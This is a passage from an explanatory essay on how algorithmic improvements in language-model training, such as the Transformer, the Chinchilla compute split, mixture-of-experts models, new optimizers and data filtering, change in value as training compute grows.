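These exponents imply that the Transformer's gain grows by about 1.5x for each tenfold increase in its compute, well below the 2.4x for text. Over a thousandfold increase, the gain grows by about 3.5x, compared with 15x for text. In speech, the LSTM did better than the Transformer at small sizes, though Droppo and Elibol expected the Transformer to become more efficient if the trends continued. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer was already several times as efficient as the LSTM at the smallest scale they compared.

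The speech experiment is good evidence that the Transformer's advantage can grow with scale even when the LSTM also gets deeper. It is weak evidence of how fast the advantage grows for text, because speech frames are a hundredth of a second long, the loss measures the error in predicted sound and not the probability of a word, and a difference of 0.03 between two exponents is small enough for uneven tuning to matter. Droppo and Elibol describe one learning-rate schedule for their models and don't mention a separate search for each size.

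### Estimates from machine translation

Gundlach and colleagues compare their 77x estimate for 2017 with two earlier ones. They attribute a 60x gain to Ho and colleagues, although Ho and colleagues' main model gives only 7.2x for the Transformer. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at 20x to 50x, an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues place at around 10^19 FLOP.

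Sanderson and colleagues took this range from the results in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer, rather than running a scaling experiment. The paper lists the training compute of several translation systems and their BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches human ones. The 20x compares the smaller of two Transformers with an older system that took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train. Sanderson and colleagues describe this as a comparison on English-to-French, but the older system's figure is for English-to-German. The 50x compares the larger Transformer with an older system on English-to-French.

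In both cases, the older system is ConvS2S, which is a convolutional network, not an LSTM. It is also an ensemble, meaning that several separately trained models produce each translation together. Training an ensemble takes several times as much compute as training one model and usually improves the score only slightly. The same results include GNMT, which does use LSTMs, so one can repeat the calculation with it for a closer comparison.

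| Language pair | Older system (BLEU) | Transformer (BLEU) | Ratio of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | ConvS2S ensemble (26.36) | smaller (27.3) | 23x |
| English–French | ConvS2S ensemble (41.29) | larger (41.8) | 52x |
| English–German | GNMT ensemble (26.30) | smaller (27.3) | 55x |
| English–French | GNMT ensemble (41.16) | larger (41.8) | 48x |
| English–German | single GNMT model (24.6) | smaller (27.3) | 7x |
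| English–French | single GNMT model (39.92) | larger (41.8) | 6x |

The ratio for LSTM systems is about 50x with ensembles and 6x or 7x with single models. These are all lower bounds because the Transformer scored higher each time, and the bounds for single models are especially loose because the score differences are larger. The smaller Transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, close to the level at which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of 77x. The translation results are compatible with 77x, but also with a much smaller or larger gain.

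The compute figures are uncertain too. *Attention Is All You Need* estimates them by multiplying training time by the number of processors and the speed each type of processor can sustain. LSTMs are hard to run in parallel, so processors may sit idle part of the time, and this method counts idle time as compute. Some of the Transformer's apparent saving in operations could therefore be a saving in training time.

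A better recurrent system appeared within a year. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018) compared the larger Transformer with RNMT+, a recurrent translation model that used several newer techniques. On English-to-French, both beat GNMT and ConvS2S by about 2 BLEU points, and RNMT+ scored slightly higher than the Transformer. RNMT+ also had about as many parameters as the larger Transformer and needed fewer operations to process an example.

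This result suggests that the recurrent systems of 2016 and 2017 were weaker than they had to be. It does not give a compute-equivalent gain, because total training compute also depends on how many examples each model is trained on. RNMT+ also used attention to look back at the source sentence, so it was not a plain LSTM. Bansal and colleagues' translation hybrid, which needed only about 8 percent more data than a Transformer, also combined an LSTM with attention. Both cases suggest that much of the plain LSTM's disadvantage comes from relying on its memory alone.

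### Newer recurrent networks

xLSTM, which Maximilian Beck, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a more recent attempt to remove the LSTM's weaknesses. It changes the gates and can store its memory as a matrix, a grid of numbers, which holds more than the LSTM's single list. The version with matrix memory can also process the tokens of a passage in parallel during training. Gundlach and colleagues left xLSTM out of their comparison because they wanted a baseline from before the Transformer.

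*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that xLSTM reaches a lower training loss than the Transformer for the same compute. The optimal xLSTM for a given compute budget is larger than the optimal Transformer, and at their optimal sizes both seem to follow the same relationship between model size and performance. A recurrent network can therefore scale at least as well as a Transformer over the range studied.

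Longer passages also increase xLSTM's advantage over the Transformer, whereas Kaplan and colleagues found that they put the plain LSTM further behind. xLSTM's computation grows in proportion to passage length, while attention's grows faster. The same was true of the plain LSTM's computation, but the model predicted later tokens too poorly to benefit. The best xLSTM size for a given compute budget hardly changes with passage length.

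If these results hold at larger scales, recurrence cannot explain why the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows. The cause would have to be something specific to the original LSTM, such as its small memory or the difficulty of making it deeper. The growing gain would still be real for a developer choosing between the two architectures in 2017, before xLSTM existed. Against xLSTM, the same Transformer has a gain below 1x.

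## Which other improvements gain more at larger scale?

The Transformer's gain over the LSTM seems to grow with training compute, and the gains from two later changes may too. One is a different division of compute between model size and training text, and the other is the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. In both cases, the gain depends a lot on whether the amount of text grows along with the size of the model.

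### Model size or training text?

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a developer with a budget of C has to choose the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D such that

C = 6 × N × D

Doubling the model means halving the text. The usual formula for how the loss depends on the two comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022:

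loss = irreducible loss + A/N^α + B/D^β

The N term is the error from having too few parameters, and the D term is the error from having too little text. When compute is divided optimally between parameters and text, shifting some from one to the other doesn't lower the loss.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute (C) on a larger model. Under their rule, model size (N) grows as C^0.73 and training data (D) as C^0.27, so a developer with 100 times as much compute trains a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow as roughly C^0.5, or about 10 times each for the same increase in compute. Their rule is called Chinchilla, after the model they trained. Pearce and Song (2024) write in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* that developers put more of their compute into model size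 and less into data in the years between the two papers.

### Why the Kaplan rule was wrong

Kaplan and colleagues left the vocabulary table out of their parameter counts, which put Transformers of different depths on a single trend. But their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters by that count, and in small models the table holds most of the network's parameters.

Pearce and Song estimate the number of parameters in the embedding table as about 47,500 times the cube root of the number of other parameters. A model with 100,000 other parameters has 2.2 million in the table, while a model with a billion has about 47 million. From the smaller model to the larger, the other parameters grow 10,000-fold but the whole model grows only about 450-fold. A researcher who ignores the table will therefore think the best model size grows much faster with compute than it does.

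To test this explanation, Pearce and Song used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in Kaplan and colleagues' size range, then analyzed the curves without counting the table. The exponent for model size was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which constants they used, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73. They also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the table. These models are tiny, but finding both rules in the same training runs is good evidence for the explanation.

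Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the error on how Kaplan and colleagues adjusted the learning rate during training. Pearce and Song tried several schedules and found that they mattered less than the parameter count. The warmup, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises gradually, may be another cause, because a warmup of fixed length takes up a larger share of a short run than of a long one. Gundlach and colleagues list it among the sources of the error, citing Tomer Porian and colleagues (2024) as well as Pearce and Song.

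### How much the correction is worth

Gundlach and colleagues calculate the gain by taking Hoffmann and colleagues' formula as the truth, with A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A developer who follows the Kaplan rule with budget C trains a model of 3.6 × 10^−6 × C^0.73 parameters on 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27 tokens. Putting these into the formula gives a reducible loss of

R = 28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756

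With the best division, reaching the same R takes only 5.4 × 10^19/R^6.51 FLOP. The gain is C divided by that amount:

gain = 1.85 × 10^−20 × C × R^6.51

The last column of the table repeats the calculation with constants from a 2024 reanalysis, which claims to correct minor errors in the original fit. Pearce and Song also use this reanalysis. The best divisions shown were calculated with the original constants.

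| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan rule: parameters, tokens | Best division: parameters, tokens | Gain | Gain, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 9 million, 1.8 billion | 28 million, 0.6 billion | 1.5x | 1.4x |
| 10^19 | 270 million, 6.2 billion | 230 million, 7.3 billion | 1.0x | 1.0x |
| 10^21 | 7.7 billion, 22 billion | 1.8 billion, 91 billion | 1.8x | 1.5x |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion, 43 billion | 5.8 billion, 370 billion | 3.7x | 2.4x |
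| 10^23 | 220 billion, 75 billion | 15 billion, 1.1 trillion | 7.3x | 3.9x |
| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion, 140 billion | 41 billion, 4.0 trillion | 18x | 7.8x |

At 10^19 FLOP the two rules give almost the same model, so there is nothing to gain. At 10^24 FLOP the Kaplan rule gives a model 29 times larger than optimal, trained on a twenty-ninth of the optimal amount of text. The gain at 10^17 FLOP probably means little, because the models at that scale are smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit their formula.

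The larger gains depend heavily on the fitted constants and on simplifications to the formula. Refitting the constants on the same data cuts the gain at 10^24 FLOP by more than half. Gundlach and colleagues also give a simpler power law for budgets from roughly 10^23 FLOP upward. Its gains of 3.0x at 10^23 and 9.5x at 10^24 are well below those from their full formula because it omits the error from model size. That error is only 13 percent of the reducible loss at 10^23, but omitting it has a large effect because the formula raises the loss to the power 6.5.

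The gain from replacing the Kaplan rule with the Chinchilla rule grows with scale because the Kaplan rule moves further from the best division of compute as compute increases. On a plot this can look like a change of exponent, since the reducible loss eventually falls only as C^−0.076 under the Kaplan rule, compared with C^−0.154 under the best division. But the Chinchilla rule involves no new architecture or training method, and a developer who already divided compute well would have had the Chinchilla exponent all along.

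### Is correcting a mistake an insight?

The gains in the table apply only to developers who followed the Kaplan rule exactly, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models, outsiders don't know which recipe the developer used. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. For the same compute, the Kaplan rule called for about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives an 11x gain from a better split between parameters and tokens for a developer who followed the rule, but only about 3x for OpenAI.

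*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay that draws on Gundlach and colleagues' results, treats the Chinchilla rule as correcting one mistake in a field that otherwise kept its settings close to the best available. It suggests that the correction took until 2022 because the mistake did little harm until training runs were very large, and because finding it required a series of expensive runs.

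The correction could still be called an insight, since it took experiments that few could afford and let developers train better models with the same compute. But if Kaplan and colleagues had counted the vocabulary table in 2020, developers would have used the better division from the start, the models of 2023 would have been about as good, and measured algorithmic progress would have been smaller. The size of the gain reflects how bad the old rule was. It seems reasonable to include the gain in a history of efficiency improvements, but it is poor evidence of how much a new idea can add to a method that developers already use well. Once the division is right, correcting it also offers no further gain.

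### How a mixture-of-experts model works

Each layer of a Transformer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. In a dense model, every token uses all of these parameters. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has many versions of the feed-forward part, called experts, and a small network, the router, selects one or a few of them for each token. The model can then have many times more parameters with little extra computation per token.

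The router computes a score for each expert from the numbers that represent the token, and picks the expert with the highest score. This choice is all or nothing, so training cannot adjust it gradually. A common solution is to multiply the expert's output by the probability that the router gave that expert. Training can then raise or lower the probability according to whether the output helped. Routers also tend to need a correction that spreads tokens evenly across experts, because an expert that receives few tokens learns little.

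### The first estimate: a gain that shrinks

In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), Clark, de las Casas and colleagues trained 168 models of six sizes, with up to 512 experts, to find out how the benefit changes with scale. They compared three ways of choosing experts: a learned router with balanced assignments, a router trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and a fixed assignment based on the token alone.

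More experts helped at every size they tried, but they helped larger models less. For the learned router, their fitted law was approximately

loss ∝ E^(−0.108 + 0.009 × log₁₀ N)

where E is the number of experts and N is the number of parameters that each token uses. With 10 million parameters, going from 8 to 64 experts lowers the loss by roughly 8 percent. With a billion, it lowers the loss by about 5 percent. In terms of model size, 128 experts let a model that uses 5 million parameters per token match a dense model of 55 million. By the same fit, a model that uses a billion would match a dense one of about 4 billion, so the advantage falls from 11x to 4x.

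The exponent in this law reaches zero when N is about a trillion, so adding experts no longer helps beyond that size. Clark and colleagues put this cutoff at 937 billion parameters for the learned router and at 85 billion and 83 billion for the other two methods.

But they had trained every model, whatever its size, on 130 billion tokens. For a model at the cutoff of 937 billion parameters, that is one token for every seven parameters, which is about the ratio under the Kaplan rule but less than a hundredth of the ratio under the Chinchilla rule. Clark and colleagues pointed out that the cutoffs depended heavily on the number of training tokens and should rise with more tokens. Their paper appeared in February 2022, a month before Hoffmann and colleagues' correction. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier laws for mixture-of-experts models,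 and Clark and colleagues' law is the only one without a term for the amount of data.

### More text and smaller experts

Two years later, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, reached the opposite conclusion. They ran more than 100 experiments on models with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters and varied the amount of training text from 16 to 130 billion tokens.

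Developers had usually made each expert as large as the feed-forward part it replaced, but Krajewski and colleagues also tried smaller experts. They split every expert into G smaller ones, where G is the granularity, and sent each token to G of them, which leaves the number of parameters used per token unchanged. With 64 full-sized experts and one choice per token, the router has 64 options. With a granularity of 8, it chooses 8 out of 512 experts, which gives about 10^17 combinations. The loss fell as granularity rose, until the router itself needed too much compute.

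Their fits also suggest why Clark and colleagues found a shrinking benefit. As the amount of text, D, grows, the part of the loss that comes from limited text falls faster in MoE models (D^−0.147) than in dense ones (D^−0.127), so MoE models benefit more from additional text. The part that comes from limited size falls more slowly in MoE models (N^−0.115) than in dense ones (N^−0.126; N here counts all the parameters). Dense models therefore eventually catch up if the models grow and the text doesn't, but the MoE advantage widens if both grow.

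Krajewski and colleagues estimate that, with compute divided optimally at each scale, an MoE model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much, and that the gain exceeds 40x beyond 10^25 FLOP. The gain therefore grows by only about 15 percent for each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grew by a factor of 2.4.

The explanation in terms of text is convincing, but the size of the gain is less certain. Judging by the published sizes, the largest MoE runs used at most about 7 × 10^19 FLOP. The 20x figure, at 2 × 10^20 FLOP, is therefore a slight extrapolation, and the 40x figure, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, extrapolates by more than five orders of magnitude. The rounded constants printed in the paper give 19x at the first scale but only about 28x at the second. The fit also has an irreducible loss of 0.47, whereas other estimates for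 web text are between 1.7 and 2.0, and it predicts a total loss of 1.37 at the largest scale. Losses on different texts and with different tokenizers are not strictly comparable, but a predicted total loss that far below other estimates of the irreducible loss is a reason not to trust the extrapolation.

### A direct test at larger scale

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group studied the same question in *Towards Greater Leverage*, using more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters. Their measure, efficiency leverage, is the compute-equivalent gain of an MoE model over a dense one. They set the learning rate and batch size (the amount of text per training step) separately for dense and MoE models, based on searches between 3 × 10^17 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

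They found that the gain follows a power law, rising as the share of active experts falls and, for a fixed design, as compute grows. They predicted a gain of more than 7x at 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.1 percent of its experts active. They then trained such a model, which has 17.5 billion parameters and uses 0.85 billion per token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The MoE model reached a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on a range of tests, with about a seventh of the dense model's compute.

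This is the most direct evidence of a large gain, because Tian and colleagues trained the compute-intensive dense model instead of extrapolating to it. But it is a single comparison, so it is better evidence for the size of the gain at that scale than for how the gain grows with scale. Neither model had the best split of compute between parameters and training tokens, and the dense one was trained on about 160 tokens per parameter.

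The two groups agree on the role of text. In Tian and colleagues' fits, the best MoE model for a budget of 10^21 FLOP is trained on about 1.7 times as much text as the best dense model, and the ratio grows with compute. The groups disagree about granularity. Krajewski and colleagues find that the best value rises with compute, from 8 at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 64 beyond 5 × 10^24. Tian and colleagues find a best range that doesn't depend on compute, 8 to 12 by their definition, or 16 to 24 by Krajewski and colleagues' definition.

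### 20x, 7x or 2x?

Part of the difference between 20x and 7x comes from the models' designs. The models in Krajewski et al. use one sixty-fourth of their expert parameters for each token, about half the share used by the model in Tian et al. According to Tian et al.'s results, using a smaller share should increase the gain. The rest of the difference may come from Krajewski et al.'s extrapolation of the dense curve to 20 times the compute. The 7x figure is therefore safer, though it applies to one design.

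Gundlach and colleagues based their figure of 2x on earlier comparisons. They ran no MoE experiments of their own because routers and load balancing are hard to get working in very small models. The comparisons they reviewed included one in image recognition that found slightly less than 2x and one in language that suggested much less. They entered 2x at every scale as a conservative estimate, so the flat line in their results is an assumption. Their account stops at 2023, before the work on smaller experts, and they note that newer ways of scaling the number of experts might make the gain depend on compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* starts from the 2x figure but raises it to perhaps 3x, because a reader pointed to refinements in the MoE model DeepSeek-V3.

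Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* objects that the 2x figure is probably too small and that the MoE gain strongly depends on scale. The figure does seem too small for current designs, but strong scale dependence is harder to defend on Krajewski and colleagues' numbers. If those numbers are correct, the MoE gain doubles between 10^20 and 10^25 FLOP, while the Transformer's gain over the LSTM, at its measured rate, would grow about 80-fold over an equally wide range.

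Work from 2026 has not settled whether the gain of a fixed design grows with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives scaling laws theoretically and identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants, not the exponents. Under those conditions the gain would be the same at every scale, contrary to Tian and colleagues' fits, though it could still be well above 2x. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) notes that most studies vary the experts but hold the attention and dense layers fixed. If developers optimized the whole design at each scale, the gain might therefore change with scale differently from any measured so far.

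All of these figures measure operations and leave out memory. Tian and colleagues' model uses 0.85 billion parameters per token, but the hardware must store all 17.5 billion, nearly three times as many as the dense model it matched. Smaller experts can also increase traffic between processors. In one of Krajewski and colleagues' runs, a granularity of 8 gave the best loss for the time taken, because at 16 the routing overhead outweighed the benefit. A developer's saving in money or time may be much smaller than the gain in FLOP.

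## Which gains stay constant, fade or reverse?

Most changes developers have made to the Transformer since 2017 give small gains that seem to stay roughly constant as training runs grow. Other gains fade, and some methods that outperform the alternatives in small runs do worse than them in large ones. Researchers sometimes disagree about which of these is happening, often because they tuned the competing methods differently.

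### Small changes to the Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Each run trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which took about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP. They tried at least three learning rates for each version and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Activation function: GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17x |
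| Position encoding: sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44x |
| Normalization: after each part of a layer to before it | 1.87x |
| Normalization formula: LayerNorm to the simpler RMSNorm | 1.09x |
| Learning-rate schedule: any of three common ones | less than 1.05x |
| Optimizer: stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to AdamW | 1.67x |

Transformers need position encodings because attention alone ignores word order. The original Transformer added a fixed wave pattern to the numbers that represent each token. Rotary encoding instead rotates the numbers that attention compares, by an angle that depends on position, so the comparison reflects the distance between two tokens. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain from rotary encoding at 1.7x. Gundlach and colleagues expect it to depend on passage length, but they used passages of only 128 tokens. Normalization rescales the numbers inside the network to keep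 them in a workable range. Normalizing before each part of a layer also makes training more stable.

Comparing how the Modern and Retro Transformers scale can show whether a gain changes with compute, which ablations at a single scale can't do. The comparison covers the four components that the Retro Transformer reverts: the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference between the two scaling exponents (0.093 and 0.089) as negligible.

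By the gain formula, the small difference between the two exponents would make the Modern Transformer's gain grow by about 11 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. That is slightly faster than the growth of the gains that Chen and colleagues count as real changes in slope. Together, the four changes gave 1.33x at a loss of 5.3, less than the product of their separate gains. If the 11 percent rate held, this combined gain would reach about 2.7x at 10^22 FLOP. However, over the range of the experiments, the difference in exponents changes the reducible loss by only about 1 percent, and slightly different tuning could do the same. The gain is probably close to constant, at least compared with the Transformer's gain over the LSTM.

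Gundlach and colleagues infer that no single component changes the exponent much. Their comparison reverts all four components together, and they didn't test the components separately at different scales, so a growing gain from one could hide a shrinking gain from another. The inference is still reasonable, because those trends would have to cancel by coincidence.

Both Transformers use AdamW, so Gundlach and colleagues tested the optimizer in a separate scaling experiment. Plain SGD had nearly the same scaling exponent as AdamW, which agrees with Hestness and colleagues' earlier result for Adam. But the SGD runs were less stable, and Gundlach and colleagues found it almost impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD on batches of more than 128 passages. Large training runs use much larger batches to keep many processors busy, so the 1.67x gain may be constant in these experiments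 but understate AdamW's advantage in a large run.

### Do the gains from new optimizers fade?

AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models. It adjusts each parameter separately, using running averages of the parameter's gradient, which measures how the loss changes as that parameter changes. It also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step (weight decay). Muon, an optimizer from 2024, works on whole matrices of parameters. It changes the averaged gradient matrix so that the update is about equally strong in every direction rather than dominated by a few. Two other optimizers, Shampoo and SOAP, also use matrix operations.

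In 2025, the team behind the Kimi language models reported that Muon gave a steady 2x gain over AdamW between 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found a much smaller gain. They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. For the smaller models, they tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped noticeably. For the largest, they extrapolated the best settings from the smaller ones.

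Wen and colleagues found that no optimizer gained more than 1.4x over a well-tuned AdamW. The gains of Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon models did no better on benchmarks than AdamW models. The researchers predicted from fitted curves that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

The gain shrank as models grew, but it rose with the amount of text each model was trained on. It would therefore rise if a developer used extra compute to train the same model for longer, but fall under the Chinchilla rule, which increases model size and text together. Muon was the best optimizer when there was little text per parameter, and SOAP was the best when there was a lot.

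A few months later, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that the gain persists if developers adjust the settings correctly as models grow. The researchers tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters, then used rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for models with up to 1.4 billion. Their learning-rate rule is meant to make each training step change a layer's output by about the same amount, however wide the layer is. They set weight decay in inverse proportion to width.

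With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all gained about 1.4x over AdamW at every size. When Qiu and colleagues kept the settings fixed, the gain quickly disappeared. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's gain fell below 1.1x at 1.4 billion parameters, similar to the result for Wen and colleagues' largest models.

Differences in how weight decay was tuned may explain part of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues retuned AdamW's weight decay as models grew, but for Muon they retuned only the learning rate, because the other settings hadn't seemed to need it in smaller models. AdamW was also the only optimizer for which they checked the extrapolated settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters. Both choices could have put Muon at a disadvantage in the largest models. Qiu and colleagues tried doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay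 for all four optimizers in their larger models, and found no improvement.

A follow-up to the first study, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), also points to weight decay. It replaces weight decay with Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each parameter matrix fixed. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's gain over AdamW was about 10 percent with weight decay and 20 to 30 percent with Hyperball, and the Hyperball gain grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters and 159 billion tokens, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's.

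That result casts doubt on the prediction that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters, since the model size and the amount of text per parameter are nearly the same as in the prediction. But it comes from a single pair of runs with manually chosen settings. Hyperball also improved Adam in a smaller test, so some of the advantage over AdamW may come from Hyperball rather than Muon.

### How tuning can create a trend

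Small tuning errors matter because language-model loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues calculate that, with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2 percent change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40 percent in compute. The dispute over whether Muon's gain is 1.4x or nothing is therefore over a difference of roughly 2 percent in loss.

Reusing settings tuned on a small model can make a constant gain appear to shrink or grow with scale. Suppose a new optimizer has a true gain of 1.4x at every scale. A researcher carefully tunes it and the old optimizer on a small model, then uses the same settings for each on a model ten times larger. If the reused settings raise the new optimizer's loss by 1 percent, the measured gain falls to about 1.15x. If they raise the old optimizer's loss by 1 percent instead, the measured gain grows to about 1.7x.

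If an old method is equally badly tuned at every scale, the new method's gain looks too large everywhere, but the bad tuning doesn't create a trend. Wen and colleagues report that many optimizer studies had run AdamW with the learning rate from GPT-3's training recipe. Changing only that setting made AdamW about twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. A new optimizer could therefore appear to have a 2x gain over the usual recipe without being any better than properly tuned AdamW.

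The need for tuning is also a drawback in itself. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW at small scale on language and image models. Muon had a lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons with equal data, but it lost more performance than AdamW when settings were chosen at random. AdamW also did better on the language models when the two were compared by training time, because the standard version of Muon's update took more than half of that time. Wen and colleagues cite work that reduced the extra computation to less than 10 percent per step, so this slowdown may depend mostly on the implementation.

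A gain may also change with scale because of batch size. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) finds that Muon works better than AdamW with very large batches, where AdamW becomes unstable or benefits less from the extra text in each step. Since developers tend to use larger batches in larger runs, Muon's gain could grow in practice even if it is constant at any fixed batch size. Qiu and colleagues used batches of only about 120,000 tokens, so they regard their 1.4x as a lower bound.

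In theory, an optimizer can change the exponent that describes how fast loss falls with training steps. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) analyzes a simple model that memorizes facts whose frequencies follow a power law. Plain gradient descent learns common facts quickly and rare ones slowly, while Muon learns them at more similar rates. After T training steps, the loss falls roughly as 1/T² with Muon, but no faster than 1/T^(1−1/β) with gradient descent. Here β is greater than 1 and describes how quickly the frequencies drop. With β = 2, the exponents are 2 for Muon and at most 0.5 for gradient descent. But the comparison is with plain gradient descent, not AdamW, and the model is far simpler than a Transformer.

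The evidence that new optimizers' gains fade is weaker than it first appeared, because the best-known decline may come from how the settings were scaled. A constant gain of around 1.4x is plausible up to about a billion parameters, but applying it to much larger models is extrapolation. Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, was trained with a variant of Muon, which shows that the method works at that size but not how much compute it saved.

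### Why a strict data filter can stop helping

Data filtering is a clearer case of a gain that fades and reverses. Developers often start from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, and remove pages that look repetitive, garbled or uninformative. A model learns more per token from the remaining text, but there is less of it. The smaller supply doesn't affect a small training run, which never gets through all the filtered text. A large run may have to repeat the same text many times, and the model learns less with each repetition.

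*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that developers chose how strictly to filter data without considering how much compute they would use for training. The paper estimated scaling laws for web data of different quality, accounting for repeated use of the same data, and used them to choose a filter for each compute budget. It found that less aggressive filtering is best for models that connect images with text when compute is plentiful.

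In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether language models eventually do best with no filter. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. One standard set of filters, RefinedWeb, kept 13 percent, and a stricter one, DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1 percent. Training on a billion tokens would take 1.5 passes through the whole sample, about 11 through the RefinedWeb version and about 70 through the DCLM-Baseline version.

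The unfiltered text gave the worst results of the six datasets at low compute and the best at high compute. Mohri and colleagues measured loss on three cleaner collections of text, so the unfiltered data eventually gave better results even on the kind of writing that filters are meant to favor. A filter's gain thus starts above 1x, shrinks as the training run repeats more text, and eventually falls below 1x.

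The reversal needed both a large model and long training. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better with the unfiltered text after enough training. Even after training on 100 billion tokens, a model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do better with unfiltered text than with text from four of the five filters.

Model size may matter because a small model has too little capacity to learn from bad text without getting worse at good text. Mohri and colleagues tested this by adding web pages with their words in random order. The smallest model always did worse with these pages. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most mixtures, perhaps because even a shuffled page shows which words tend to occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

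The reversal takes far more compute when more text is available. A billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text needed about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens to beat one trained on RefinedWeb, and about ten passes when the sample had 10 billion tokens. A sample 15 times larger therefore needed about 150 times as much compute. Extrapolating to a version of Common Crawl with 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10^30 FLOP, around 2,000 times the compute they cite for the largest training runs.

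For now, developers have good reason to keep filtering. The reversal is well supported in small samples, but the 10^30 figure comes from extrapolating the trend to a collection 24,000 times larger than any Mohri and colleagues tested. Their samples also contained relatively few duplicate pages, which are more common in the full collection. Their experiments included no mixture-of-experts models or artificially generated text. Generated text could delay the reversal by giving developers more good text, or prevent it if bad text helps mainly by discouraging memorization.

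### Architectures that change places

The ranking of architectures, like that of data filters, depends on scale. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures across a range of sizes and found that the best one was not the same at every scale. The ten included the standard Transformer, mixture-of-experts Transformers, convolutional networks, and Performers, which approximate attention using less compute.

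This result predates most of the recent work on the MIT experiments' central question, and it gave researchers reason to doubt a single multiplier by 2022. But the change in ranking alone doesn't explain why the curves cross. The exponents may really differ, or one architecture's settings may have suited small models better than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues describe this study's comparison of mixture-of-experts models with ordinary Transformers as noisy and say that the two scaled similarly.

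Optimizer rankings can also reverse during a training run. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimizers sometimes crossed several times as the learning rate fell toward the end of training. An optimizer that looks better halfway through a long run may therefore finish behind, so researchers can't safely treat intermediate points of a long run as the results of shorter, completed runs.

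### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

All the gains above concern pretraining, the main training run in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use further training, called post-training, to make the model more useful. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Performance is usually measured as a pass rate, the percentage of attempts that succeed, which can't exceed 100 percent.

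Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) comparing reinforcement-learning recipes, mostly on mathematics problems with a model of 8 billion parameters. They fitted the pass rate R to an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

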